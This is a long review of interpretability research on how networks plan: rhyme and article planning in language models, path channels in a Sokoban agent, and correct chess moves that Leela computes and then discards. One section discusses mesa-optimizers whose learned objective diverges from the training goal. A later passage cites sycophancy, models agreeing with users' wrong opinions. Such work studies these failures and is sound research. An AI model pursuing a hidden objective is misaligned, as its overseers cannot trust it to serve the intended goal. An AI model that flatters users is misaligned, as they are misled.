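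They also tested these features outside poetry by activating them while the models continued 100 simple children's stories. The models often wrote the chosen word, and the larger ones more often built a phrase around it, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". But few continuations contained the word while also making sense and adapting the context to it, and the effect depended heavily on how strongly the features were activated. The features also appeared in only a small minority of couplets. The evidence that these models plan a phrase is therefore stronger than the evidence that they plan a line.

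### Articles and answers

The shortest plans concern the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on "accountant" in the sentence about financial records. Hanna and Ameisen found that the two smallest Qwen3 models always wrote "a", while Qwen3-14B wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. The models between these sizes sometimes wrote "an" where it was needed.

They then looked for features that were active just before the article and represented the planned word. When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting these features to zero often made it fail. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying their activity by five often corrected the mistake, including in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because models write the more common article by default.

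A feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly because the two words often occur together. To check this, the researchers boosted the feature while holding all others fixed. Its effect on "an" became much weaker, so most of the effect must pass through other features, including ones that promote the article. They found a similar mechanism for choosing between "is" and "are" before a number. Smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so computing the answer isn't enough for a model to plan with it.

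Maar and colleagues ran a related test with questions whose answers take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering at the question mark changed the answer and shifted the article to match in all 23 models. This is one reason they describe implicit planning as universal from 1 billion parameters. However, the steering vector is an average over questions that a model would normally answer with "an eye" or "a heart", so it may encode the upcoming article as well as the noun, and the article could change without depending on the noun. Holding other features fixed, as Hanna and Ameisen did, would help separate the two explanations.

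Responding to a plan is also different from making one. The 4B and 8B Qwen3 models often failed to write "an" on their own but wrote it when researchers boosted the models' representation of the upcoming noun. Successful steering therefore shows that a model can adapt its next word to a planned one, but the model does so less often without steering.

### Searching for plans in code

All these experiments start from a word that the researchers expect the model to plan. Nainani and colleagues developed a procedure that can find planned words in any text. A typical prompt for Gemma-2-2B involves 26 layers, about 16,000 features per layer and 100 tokens, or some 42 million combinations, so most of the steps serve to narrow the search:

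1. Find the features that matter for the next token. The researchers keep the smallest set that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction when they set everything else to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
2. Keep the features that favour a token the model writes later, and group those at the same layer and position that favour the same token. A group contains about 50 features on average.
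3. Suppress each group at several strengths and let the model continue. The group remains a candidate if the next token changes, at least one token in between changes and the later token disappears.
4. Trace each remaining group back to the earliest position where suppressing it still has this effect.
5. Test the other features just before the later token. Those that affect it only at that point count as improvisation.

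On the "grab it" couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No group of features met the criteria for planning at any point in the line. The word "habit" seems to have come from two influences that combined at the end of the line: the sound, and phrases about compulsion such as "had to". Features for "habit" affected only the last word.

The researchers also applied the procedure to 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model solves. It detected planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive for the other 36. In one planned case, the model had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. It began its code with the variable name "digits" because it was about to sort the list. When the researchers suppressed features for "sort", it began with "max_num =" instead, never sorted the list and failed the tests.

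Another example is less convincing. The model has to compute a tetrahedral number using a formula that contains the factor (n+2). The procedure traces the plan for this "2" back to the first layer at the word "find" in the instruction. At that point, the model has not yet read what to find, so the feature can't be a plan for this formula. Suppressing it may have disrupted how the model processed the task, which would also make the "2" disappear. The procedure can therefore label a feature as a plan merely because the later text depends on it.

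The base model, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign from a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the correct answer. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning refines existing plans instead of creating the ability to plan. This is tentative because there were only 24 tasks, and the planned ones may just have been harder.

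### How common latent planning is

The two groups reach different conclusions, but most of their measurements are compatible. Maar and colleagues call planning universal, while Ma and Rui find a planning site at the line break in one of 14 models. Both find that most models respond to interventions on the rhyme word and hardly at all to those on the line break, and that Gemma-3-27B responds to both. Their conclusions differ because Ma and Rui require the information to move to the line break, while Maar and colleagues accept either position, as long as the model produces the new rhyme and changes the words before it to fit.

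Hanna and Ameisen find little planning across a whole line in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Jacopin finds no planning at the line break in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, and Nainani and colleagues find none in their 2-billion-parameter model's couplet. These results are consistent with line-long planning in the Claude models, which are probably much larger. But size can't fully explain the differences between models, because Gemma2 9B uses the line break and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't.

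Training may explain some of the difference. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage backward planning. During pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an" from the training text, so the mistake doesn't affect its later predictions. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own words, so poor preparation affects what it writes next. The higher planning scores that Maar and colleagues measured in instruction-tuned models fit this idea, but nobody has tested it by following one model through such training.

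Differences in method also limit comparisons between models. Maar and colleagues multiply every steering vector by 1.5, but Jacopin found that the lengths of such vectors vary more than tenfold between models, from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. The same multiplier may therefore steer some models much more strongly than others. When Jacopin repeated the experiment with three of the models, steering that reduced rhyming in one model increased it in another.

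The claim that nearly all language models plan is defensible for a phrase or an article. But the direct evidence that models choose a specific word a whole line ahead comes from two Claude models, and the evidence for Opus comes from a single couplet.

### One word compared with a route

Even in Haiku, the plan is much smaller than a Sokoban plan. It consists of one word, or two candidates for that word, about six words before the model writes it. Specifying one word takes at most about 17 bits, and specifying one of the ten rhyme families takes 3.3. A Sokoban plan can reach 50 moves ahead and take up to 149 bits.

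The Sokoban agent's plan also specifies the order of moves. If a box has to go right and then up, the directions on successive squares represent both steps, and researchers can change one without changing the other. Nobody has found the words "His hunger was like a starving" represented in order at Haiku's line break. The "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which promote "like" when that word is due. Haiku seems to choose the line's last word early and work out the words before it as it writes.

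The closest thing in Sokoban to the planned word "rabbit" is the target square. Editing the planned word in Haiku changes the words leading up to it, but when Taufeeque and colleagues edited a box's next target in Sokoban, the intervention worked in only about 5% of cases. Editing the direction of the box's next push redirected it about half the time. The contrast between Haiku and Sokoban may be exaggerated, because the probe for the next target was not very accurate and may not have let the researchers edit the agent's goal reliably.

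The edits also last for different lengths of time. The Sokoban agent recomputes its plan at every tick and often returns to a better route once researchers stop intervening. In a language model, the activations at a finished token don't change, so the model can use the same edited line break when it produces each later word. If the injected "green" doesn't rhyme, the model can outweigh it with other information but can't correct it. This may partly explain why one edit can control a whole line.

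Couplets may also give a model little reason to plan the order of its words. Many lines can end in "rabbit", and an awkward start rarely makes the rhyme impossible, whereas one wrong push in Sokoban can make a level unsolvable. A closer comparison would need a text task in which several later words must come in a fixed order and an early mistake rules out the correct ending. Researchers could then edit a middle step and test whether the model adjusts the steps before and after it.

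## Tracing how a plan is built, from weights and circuits

Probes and edits show that the Sokoban agent holds a plan and acts on it, but not how the network produces the plan. To find that out, researchers have to examine the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting learned search* for the DRC(3,3) agent whose pacing they had studied earlier. Their study, which also appeared as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, is the fullest account so far of a planning algorithm that a network learned by itself.

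### One kernel for every square and tick

A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer's hidden state holds at each square, viewed across the whole board. The three layers have 96 channels in total. One channel influences another through a kernel, a 3×3 grid of weights. If A is the sending channel and K the kernel, the receiving channel gets this contribution at square (x, y):

Σ K(i, j) · A(x + i, y + j), where i and j each run over −1, 0 and 1

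The nine weights are the same at every square because the network is convolutional, and at every tick because the agent runs the same three layers repeatedly. A kernel that copies "right" from each square to its right-hand neighbour does so across the whole board, at every tick, and in levels the agent has never seen. A researcher who understands these nine weights therefore understands one step in building a plan, wherever it happens.

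The layer then combines four sums of such contributions, called gates:

c = f · c_old + i · j
h = o · tanh(c)

Here h is the hidden state, c is the cell state, and f, i, j and o are the gates at that square. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each component with its average value at the first tick of every move. Replacing the old cell state reduced the agent's performance by about 21%, and replacing f reduced it by about 3%. The agent solved no levels when any one of h, i, j or o was replaced, so the researchers concentrated on those four.

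### Path channels

Most of the 96 channels have a recognisable function. Twenty are active on squares from which a box will move in one particular direction, and ten are active on squares from which the agent will. Another 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, eight represent the next move, and 21 have no clear label.

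To check the labels, the researchers predicted each channel's activations from the current board and the agent's later moves. For box channels, these predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations, compared with 21% for predictions from the current board alone. So these channels carry information about the future that isn't directly visible on the board.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can store two plans for the same square. For example, one box may cross a square moving right and another may later cross it moving down. The short-term "right" channel is active at that square and suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while a long-term channel stores the later push. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and the later push moves into the short-term "down" channel.

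Taufeeque and colleagues then tested whether these channels hold the agent's memory of its plan. They overwrote a group of channels with the values the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting from a blank state. This kept whatever the network can work out within a single move but erased everything older. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Overwriting 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the size of the groups doesn't explain the gap.

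They also edited the channels directly to make the agent move in a different direction. The table compares the results with the best-case figures from their earlier probes.

| What the edit changes | Editing channels | Editing with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Planned box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Planned agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |
| Both | 88.1% | – |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% | – |
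| Next move, across the board | 99.7% | – |

For boxes, the advantage over the probe lies within the margin of error. The advantage is much clearer for the agent's own movement.

The weights also help explain why edits to the agent's path often fail. While the agent is pushing a box, the network derives the agent's path from the box's path. For example, one kernel copies the "box down" channel into an "agent down" channel, shifted up by one square, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. Other kernels fill in the walks between pushes. Four channels then pick out the move at the agent's current square, and four more spread this move across the board, where the output network reads it.

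### Starting, extending and stopping a path

The encoder, which processes the picture of the board, starts the paths. It has no nonlinear steps, so the researchers could multiply its weights with a gate's to get a single 9×9 kernel. In the box channels, these kernels respond to boxes and targets a few squares away. The "right" channel, for instance, activates on squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target, so a path can start from both ends at once.

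Two types of kernel then lengthen the paths. Straight-extension kernels continue a path in its current direction, with separate versions for extending forward from the box and backward from the target. Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so that a path going down can continue to the right. The straight-extension kernels have larger weights, so paths tend to turn only where they can't continue straight.

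On their own, these kernels would extend a path through walls and past the target. The encoder and the channels that mark fixed features of the board prevent this by adding negative values at obstacles and targets. As the agent carries out the plan, the encoder also detects the new positions of the agent and boxes and removes completed moves.

### Backing out of a dead end

The extension kernels carry negative values as well as positive ones. When a path hits a wall, the o gate can become strongly negative there. The kernel that extends paths in the opposite direction then erases the path by carrying the negative value back along it.

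Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a 20×20 level. A path growing back from the target reached a fork and continued straight, because the kernels that extend a path straight are stronger than those that turn it. It met a wall, turned, and ran into another wall. Negative values then travelled back towards the fork and weakened this first branch, while the other branch grew and joined the path coming from the box. When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive, the network kept the blocked branch and planned a route through the wall.

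For a broader test, the researchers searched 512 levels for squares where the plan's activation more than halved in one step, just after a neighbouring square became negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They think the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also serve other purposes, such as choosing between directions. Since the test includes only cases where a path had already faded next to a negative value, it doesn't show how often the agent abandons paths in this way.

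Here the network's plan starts down one branch, then switches to another. A single path that lengthens at a steady rate could explain the corridor results, but not this switch.

### Choosing between two equal routes

When two routes are both open, the network chooses between them through what the researchers call a winner-takes-all mechanism. Each short-term box channel strengthens itself and suppresses the channels for other directions at the same square, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains. The long-term channels are not part of this mechanism, which protects plans for later pushes.

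An idealised example shows how the steps fit together. The board has walls on the right and at the bottom, and open floor on the left and at the top, so the player can get behind the box.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | box | floor | floor |
| **B** | floor | wall | floor |
| **C** | floor | floor | target |

The box can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. In this simplified version, paths grow by one square per tick at each end. After the third tick, the strengths at the box's square are 0.55 for "down" and 0.50 for "right". On each later tick, each direction's new strength is twice its own strength minus the other's, kept between 0 and 1.

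| Tick | Down, then right | Right, then down |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the encoder starts paths | "down" at A1, "right" at C2 | "right" at A1, "down" at B3 |
| 2: straight kernels extend them | "down" at B1, "right" at C1 | "right" at A2, "down" at A3 |
| 3: turn kernels strengthen the corners | "down" at B1 supports "right" at C1 | "right" at A2 supports "down" at A3 |
| 4: the directions compete at A1 | "down" rises to 0.60 | "right" falls to 0.45 |
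| 5 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 onwards | the route stays | negative values erase A2, A3 and B3 |

Stopping signals act throughout. At tick 2, a turn kernel would also put "right" at B1, which would push the box into the wall at B2, but a negative value from the wall cancels it. At tick 3, a negative value from the target cancels the output of the straight kernels, which would otherwise extend both paths past C3.

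In a real level with two equal routes, both were visible by the second tick, and the network had settled on "down" at the box's square by the sixth. "Down" won because its channel strengthens itself slightly more than the "right" channel does. When the researchers set the kernels between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active. They tested this on only one handmade level, but the test is precise because it removes only the connections thought to make the choice.

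In another handmade level, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes already in its state, one 13 squares long and one 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network selected the longer route, because it reached the target with a higher activation. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was two squares short, the network selected the shorter route. So the network seems to favour the route that connects first and most strongly. Shorter routes usually win because they take fewer steps to complete.

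### Levels that are too long

The agent's planned paths weaken as they get longer, and more thinking time doesn't help if a path fades before its ends can meet. The agent learned on 10×10 boards, and its plans fade after about 10 to 15 squares on much larger ones. In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on zig-zag levels, which consist of one long winding route. It solved them up to 15×15 squares but failed from 16×16 onwards, however many thinking steps they gave it.

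In the later study, the researchers tested this explanation by multiplying the kernels through which the layers read the hidden state, including the extension kernels, by 1.2. With these stronger weights, paths reached further, and the agent solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. It also solved a 40×40 version of the level with the fork, which the unmodified network could solve at 20×20 but not at 30×30. Larger factors sometimes helped but made the network unstable. At 1.4, the plan for a 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

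The account explained the failure and suggested a repair that worked, which is good evidence for it. But the evidence is less specific than it could be, because scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. Some of the benefit must therefore come from other connections.

### How complete the account is

The clean patterns described above are averages over many kernels. The researchers also show the individual kernels that extend "box down", and most do not match the ideal pattern. The average may still describe their combined effect, but the network doesn't contain a single clean kernel for each job.

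The mechanism seems to recur across training runs. The researchers found path channels and extension kernels in four more independently trained agents, most of which also had clear winner-takes-all connections. In the main agent, those connections appeared between 10 and 19 million training steps, within the first 1% of training.

Some behaviour remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, and the account doesn't cover how it decides to switch. Moving the agent or an obstacle by a single square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The 21 unlabelled channels matter more on difficult levels, so they may help produce this behaviour.

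### Whether the agent searches

The textbook version of search has four components. The agent has something similar to each of them.

| Component | Textbook search | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | A description of the whole situation after each move | A separate path for each box |
| Transition model | Predicts the result of each action | Extension kernels activate the next square |
| Heuristic | Decides what to explore next | Straight before turns, from both ends |
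| Value | A score for each plan | Strength of the activations along a path |

Bush and colleagues described the agent's planning as a parallelised bidirectional search, based on examples of decoded plans. Some of these came from levels without the agent's own figure or levels where walls appeared or vanished partway through. The kernels now show that plans do grow from both ends, and where this growth comes from.

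The kernels also bear on Taufeeque and colleagues' earlier doubts about search. The level with two equal routes gives an example of simultaneous plans, which they had not found before. The failure of their value probe makes more sense if value is only the strength of a path, spread over many squares and still changing as the path competes with others, because there may then be no single number for a probe to find.

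When planning the route of a single box, the agent searches in a limited sense. It develops several partial routes, weakens those that run into walls and keeps the strongest. But it evaluates routes crudely, favoring those that are unblocked and connect early.

The evidence is weaker for whole solutions. Nobody has shown that the agent develops two complete solutions, with the boxes pushed in different orders, and compares them.

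### Whether it is a mesa-optimizer

The dispute matters to AI safety researchers because of a concept from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, even though it keeps water in a bottle very well, because it doesn't search for anything. Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that earn a high reward. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer.

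The network's objective may differ from the one used in training. In an example by Hubinger and colleagues, an agent gets a reward for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. The agent may learn to look for red things instead, and nobody would notice until it encountered a blue door.

In 2024, the research organisation FAR AI called the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimizer in a post titled *Pacing outside the box*. A reader objected that the definition requires internal search, and that extra time might only let the network extract more complex features from the board. The objection was fair because the evidence at that point was mostly behavioural. Examining the kernels resolves much of it, because they show what the network does with the extra time.

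Taufeeque and colleagues now say that the agent settles the question of whether mesa-optimizers with agent-like behaviour exist. They point to its planning process and to a learned value function that differs slightly from the training reward. The reward penalizes every step, but the strength of a path doesn't reflect its length, a difference they consider benign. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues are a little more cautious in the slides for a talk on the work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, where they speak of "sort of a value function".

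That caution seems right. The definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and the agent's objective is hard to locate. The target channels mark where paths should end, which is at least part of a goal. But the preference for short routes exists only in the way the kernels work, and the network never seems to compare routes by length. Whether the agent counts as a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented". The evidence would be stronger if editing the target channels made the agent plan, in the same way, to push a box to an ordinary square.

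### A small transformer that works backwards

A transformer can learn a related procedure without recurrence. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees of 16 nodes, where each node has at most two children. The prompt lists the connections, the goal and the root, and the network writes the path from the root to the goal. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

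At each fork, the network has to know which branch leads to the goal. It finds out by working backwards:

1. The first layer stores each connection at one position, so that every child's position also contains its parent. It also copies the goal to the end of the prompt.
2. The next layer looks up the goal's parent, and each later layer moves up by one more connection.
3. If the goal is too far away, the network uses other positions to trace separate pieces of path at the same time, then joins the pieces in the last layers.
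4. As a fallback, it favours children of the current node that have children of their own, since a dead end can't lead any further.

With six layers, the network can climb five connections directly. To check this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced an attention head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head only supplies that node, the swap should not affect performance. On paths of up to five connections, the network performed almost as well as before. Replacing the separately traced pieces had no effect on paths of up to four connections, hardly any at five and a clear effect beyond that. Their detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the connections from the bottom of the tree upwards.

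This resembles backward extension in Sokoban, but the task is much easier. Each node has only one parent, so there is only one path up, and the network needs no equivalent of winner-takes-all. The network has to learn the climbing step separately in each layer, because the layers don't share weights. The Sokoban agent reuses the same kernels at every tick, so it can build a longer path with more time, at least until the signal fades.

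A transformer can write out intermediate steps instead of using extra layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of task in a one-layer transformer, which writes the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it.

### Leela and language models

No comparable account exists for Leela. Jenner and colleagues identified heads that carry information between the squares of future moves, but say they have no precise description of the algorithm. Leela has about 85 times as many parameters as the Sokoban agent, and its 15 layers all have different weights, so an explanation of one layer doesn't carry over to the next. Attention can also connect any two squares, with a strength that depends on the board position, whereas a Sokoban kernel always connects the same neighbouring squares with the same weights.

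Researchers who study language models face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method behind the "rabbit" result. For a single prompt, the method produces a graph showing which features contributed to the output and how they influenced one another.

A graph for the "grab it" couplet therefore doesn't show whether or how the model plans other couplets. Researchers can trace many prompts and look for recurring patterns, as Hanna and Ameisen did for "a" and "an", but they are still generalising from samples. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that all the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku together might describe more computation than their account of the Sokoban agent. But a kernel's weights apply to every level the agent could play, including untested ones.

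## Correct solutions that a network computes and then discards

Leela also looks ahead in puzzles that it gets wrong. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of these in which an earlier layer favours the winning move but the output does not. In these positions, a researcher could find the right continuation inside the network and still fail to predict the move Leela plays.

### Reading a move from every layer

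Their main tool is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. A network normally applies its output step only after the last layer. The lens applies the same step to the activations after an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the network would make if the remaining layers added nothing. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that this prediction shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model will output. Later layers may overwrite that information, and may also use information that never appears as a top prediction.

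Most current language models add each layer's result to a running total and normalise (rescale) only copies of that total. Researchers can therefore take the total after any layer, normalise it once and pass it to the output step. Leela normalises the total itself, twice per layer:

h′ = Norm(α·h + A(h))
h_next = Norm(α·h′ + F(h′))

Here h is the vector at a square, A is the attention step, F is the feed-forward step that updates each square separately, and α is a constant of about 2.34. To get an output from an early layer, Sandmann and colleagues set A and F to zero in all later layers but kept the normalisations, which the output step depends on. They avoided trained versions of the lens because those are fitted to match the final output and would hide any difference between it and the early layer's output.

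To check that the readouts make sense, the researchers had the layers, numbered 0 to 14, play chess against one another. Playing strength rose from 351 Elo at the input to 993 after layer 5, 1,117 after layer 11 and 1,670 after layer 13. The complete network reached 2,268, so the last layer alone adds about 600 points.

The leading move can change several times from layer to layer. In a puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, the input readout favours queen moves and the early layers favour captures. The knight move leads at layer 6, a losing queen check at layers 9 and 10, and a rook move at layer 12. The knight move's probability then rises to 49% at layer 13 and 88% in the output.

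### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the output. They used Jenner and colleagues' filters for hard tactical positions, and required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the preceding moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

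In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice. The correct first move is usually a check or a capture, but Leela chooses a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of these mates come on the player's second move.

A correct move could also rank first at some layer by luck. Early layers favour captures, and 77.9% of the correct moves are captures, so a greedy rule would sometimes pick the correct move without looking ahead. The look-ahead tests make this less likely as a general explanation. In 85.9% of the puzzles where the researchers could run the test, patching the third move's landing square had a larger effect than 95% of patches at random squares. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

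Those results show that look-ahead is present, but not that it produced the earlier solution. Sandmann and colleagues tested this more directly on 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still led at layer 13. In head L12H12, they removed the weight that links the third move's landing square to the first move's. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they removed the head's other 4,095 weights. Also removing the matching weight in a second head raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. In the remaining puzzles, the network may have found the move with a simpler rule.

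"Forgotten" also suggests a sharper change than usually occurs. The median probability of the correct move falls from 26% at layer 13 to 16% in the output, so Leela often still gives it some probability. In 56% of the puzzles, another move already leads at layer 13. The correct move often loses the lead at the last feed-forward step, since it ranks first just before that step in 63.4% of the puzzles.

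### Steering away from safe play

The quiet replacements suggested that late layers favour safety. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used the handwritten evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, which score features such as king safety and threats. For each layer they computed the expected change in a feature:

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here π(m) is the layer's probability for move m, and c is the feature's score. If a layer gives 70% to a move that raises king safety by 10 and 30% to one that lowers it by 20, its preference for king safety is +1. In ordinary games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

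The researchers then calculated which change in the activations would most increase each preference in the output, averaged it over 10,000 ordinary positions, and steered Leela in that direction or against it. The best setting, applied at layer 13, reduced the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats. They selected it on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where Leela solved 519 puzzles it had failed without steering but failed 129 it had solved, raising the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set.

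This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, because the steering direction contains no information about any puzzle's solution. But the same setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so steering does more than uncover solutions Leela had already found. It may partly work by making forcing moves more attractive, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a check, capture or sacrifice.

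Sandmann and colleagues tested this alternative by measuring how well each Stockfish feature distinguishes such moves from others. Features that distinguished them better also tended to steer better, but the correlation was moderate, and three of the four safety features steered better than the correlation predicted.

Steering at layer 2 was nearly as effective. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to normal through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the improvement appeared in the last layer. The early change therefore mostly weakened the late override and did little to strengthen the earlier solution. Nobody has yet traced how the weights implement the preference for safety. Forgotten puzzles also occur in four other Leela networks, but the steering and look-ahead tests cover only one network.

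### The training target and external search

Training probably did not reward Leela for the wrong moves it gives on the forgotten puzzles. During training, the engine plays against itself and runs a tree search at each position, and the network learns to predict what share of the search's visits each move receives. Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on the forgotten puzzles with the original settings. On average, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits, and it received the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles.

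These positions most likely never occurred in training. If they had, the objective would have pushed Leela towards the solution. The last layer's preference appears to work in most positions but carry over to some where it fails. Consistent with this, layer 13 is closer to the training target than the output is in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones.

The same kind of search corrects most of the errors when the full engine plays. At each position in its tree, the engine next explores the move with the highest value of

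Q(m) + c · P(m) · √N / (1 + n(m))

P(m) is the network's probability for move m, n(m) is the number of visits to m, N is the total number of visits to all moves, and Q(m) is the average evaluation of the positions reached through m. The factor c sets the weight given to exploration. A low P(m) delays the first visits to a sacrifice, but a high Q(m) leads to more visits once the search has evaluated the positions that follow.

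The evaluations come from a second output of the same network, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. On average, it gives a 22% chance of winning at the start of a forgotten puzzle and 76% after the correct first move, so the network often rates the position as winning one move later.

The table shows how often the engine plays the correct first move at different search limits. A node is one position in the search tree, and with one node the engine plays the network's top move.

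| Puzzles | Move probabilities from | 1 node | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Output | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Output | 100% | 99.98% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Solved | Layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

The zero and the 100% in the first column follow from how the researchers chose the puzzles. The other figures show that the override mainly lengthens the search. Removing the last layer would be a poor fix because, without search, the network would then fail almost a quarter of the puzzles it now solves.

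The forgotten puzzles show that detecting a plan in the network does not predict its action, since patching, ablation and probes give similar results whether or not Leela plays the winning move. They also show that a network can play the wrong move even after finding a plan.

The Sokoban probes could easily miss a correct plan that the agent computed and then dropped, because their labels come from what the agent later did. If a probe decoded such a plan, the result would count as a probe error. To find these plans, researchers would have to compare the decoded plan with an independent solution at each tick.

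### Overridden answers in language models

Evidence of late overrides in language models is older. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification tasks with worked examples whose labels were all wrong. GPT-J's average accuracy was 37.4% with the full model and 47.7% with the layers after layer 16 switched off. Switching off only the attention heads in those layers gave 47.6%, while switching off only the feed-forward steps gave 38.0%. The late heads were copying false labels from the prompt. In Leela, by contrast, the last feed-forward step causes much of the override. The two cases also differ in what counts as an error, because a wrong label is arguably the right way to continue a prompt full of wrong labels.

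*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that a similar intervention, disabling attention from a middle-to-late layer onwards, made six models more accurate on negated questions.

The closest match to a forgotten puzzle comes from a counting task. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times. In Llama-3.2-3B, the lens shows "10" after layers 24 and 25. The feed-forward step in layer 26 then changes this to "14", which the model outputs.

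However, the lens also gives "10" at that point for lists of 11 and 12 apples, so the number may be a default guess rather than a count. Linear probes recover the count almost perfectly, but they may be detecting the length of the prompt, since the prompts differ only in the length of the list. Replacing the feed-forward step's output with its average on lists of different words changed the answer for ten apples from 14 to 11, which is still wrong.

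*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on a larger set of prompts about how often a letter occurs in a word. The models performed close to chance, although probes at the end of the word recovered the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answers "1". When it is wrong, its last layer shifts about 30 percentage points of probability towards that answer. This shows a late bias towards a default, much like Leela's bias towards safety, but it does not establish that the correct count was ever the top prediction.

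How often hidden answers occur depends on how they are defined. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) tested eight models on factual questions. It counted a correct answer as readable if the answer's first token scored higher in the middle layers than up to eight wrong answers to questions of the same kind. The correct answer was readable with the lens in 23% to 42% of failures, but with all three of the paper's readout methods in only 10% to 16%. A control probe trained on random labels reached 10% to 15%, about the rate expected from guessing among nine candidates.

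Their standard is much weaker than the one for chess, where the correct move has to beat every other legal move. Readable answers were also not close to reaching the output. When the researchers strengthened the correct first token in the final activations to the level typical of successful answers, they recovered that token in 83% to 92% of all failures, but less often for readable answers than for unreadable ones with a similar initial deficit. Only 31% to 38% of the full answers were correct after this change.

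Sandmann and colleagues also cite sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, as a parallel. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put a wrong opinion before multiple-choice questions, and seven models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the lens never shows a strong preference for the correct answer once the user has stated an opinion. The opinion seems to prevent the right answer from forming, so there is little for the model to override.

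Errors can also arise much earlier in the network. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined 73 clips for which a model answered correctly from the sound but wrongly from its own written caption. In 58.9% of them, the wrong idea had become dominant within the first fifth of the network's layers.

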